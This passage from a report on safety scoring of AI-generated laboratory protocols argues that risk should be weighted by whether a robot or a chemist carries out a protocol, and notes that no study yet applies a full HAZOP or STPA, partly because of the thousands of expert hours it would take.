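*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review, says the risk from an agent depends on what it has authority to do, whether its actions are reversible, which substances and equipment it can affect, and what an error would lead to. By that reasoning, a score should weight the same omission more heavily when a robot will carry out the protocol immediately than when a chemist will edit it first. None of the scoring schemes described here makes that distinction.

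### The absence of a full HAZOP or STPA

No published study appears to score AI-generated laboratory protocols with a full HAZOP or STPA. In the nearest work, Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* proposes it for advanced AI systems in general. Researchers have also graded HAZOPs written by AI models, usually of industrial plants.

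One likely reason is the time required. Leggett's full matrix takes almost 11 hours for a ten-step protocol, so applying it to all 376 protocols in the BioMARS study would take about 4,000 hours of meetings, with several experts in each. A study of ten or 20 protocols would be far more manageable, and could show whether the quicker scores detect the same omissions as a HAZOP team.
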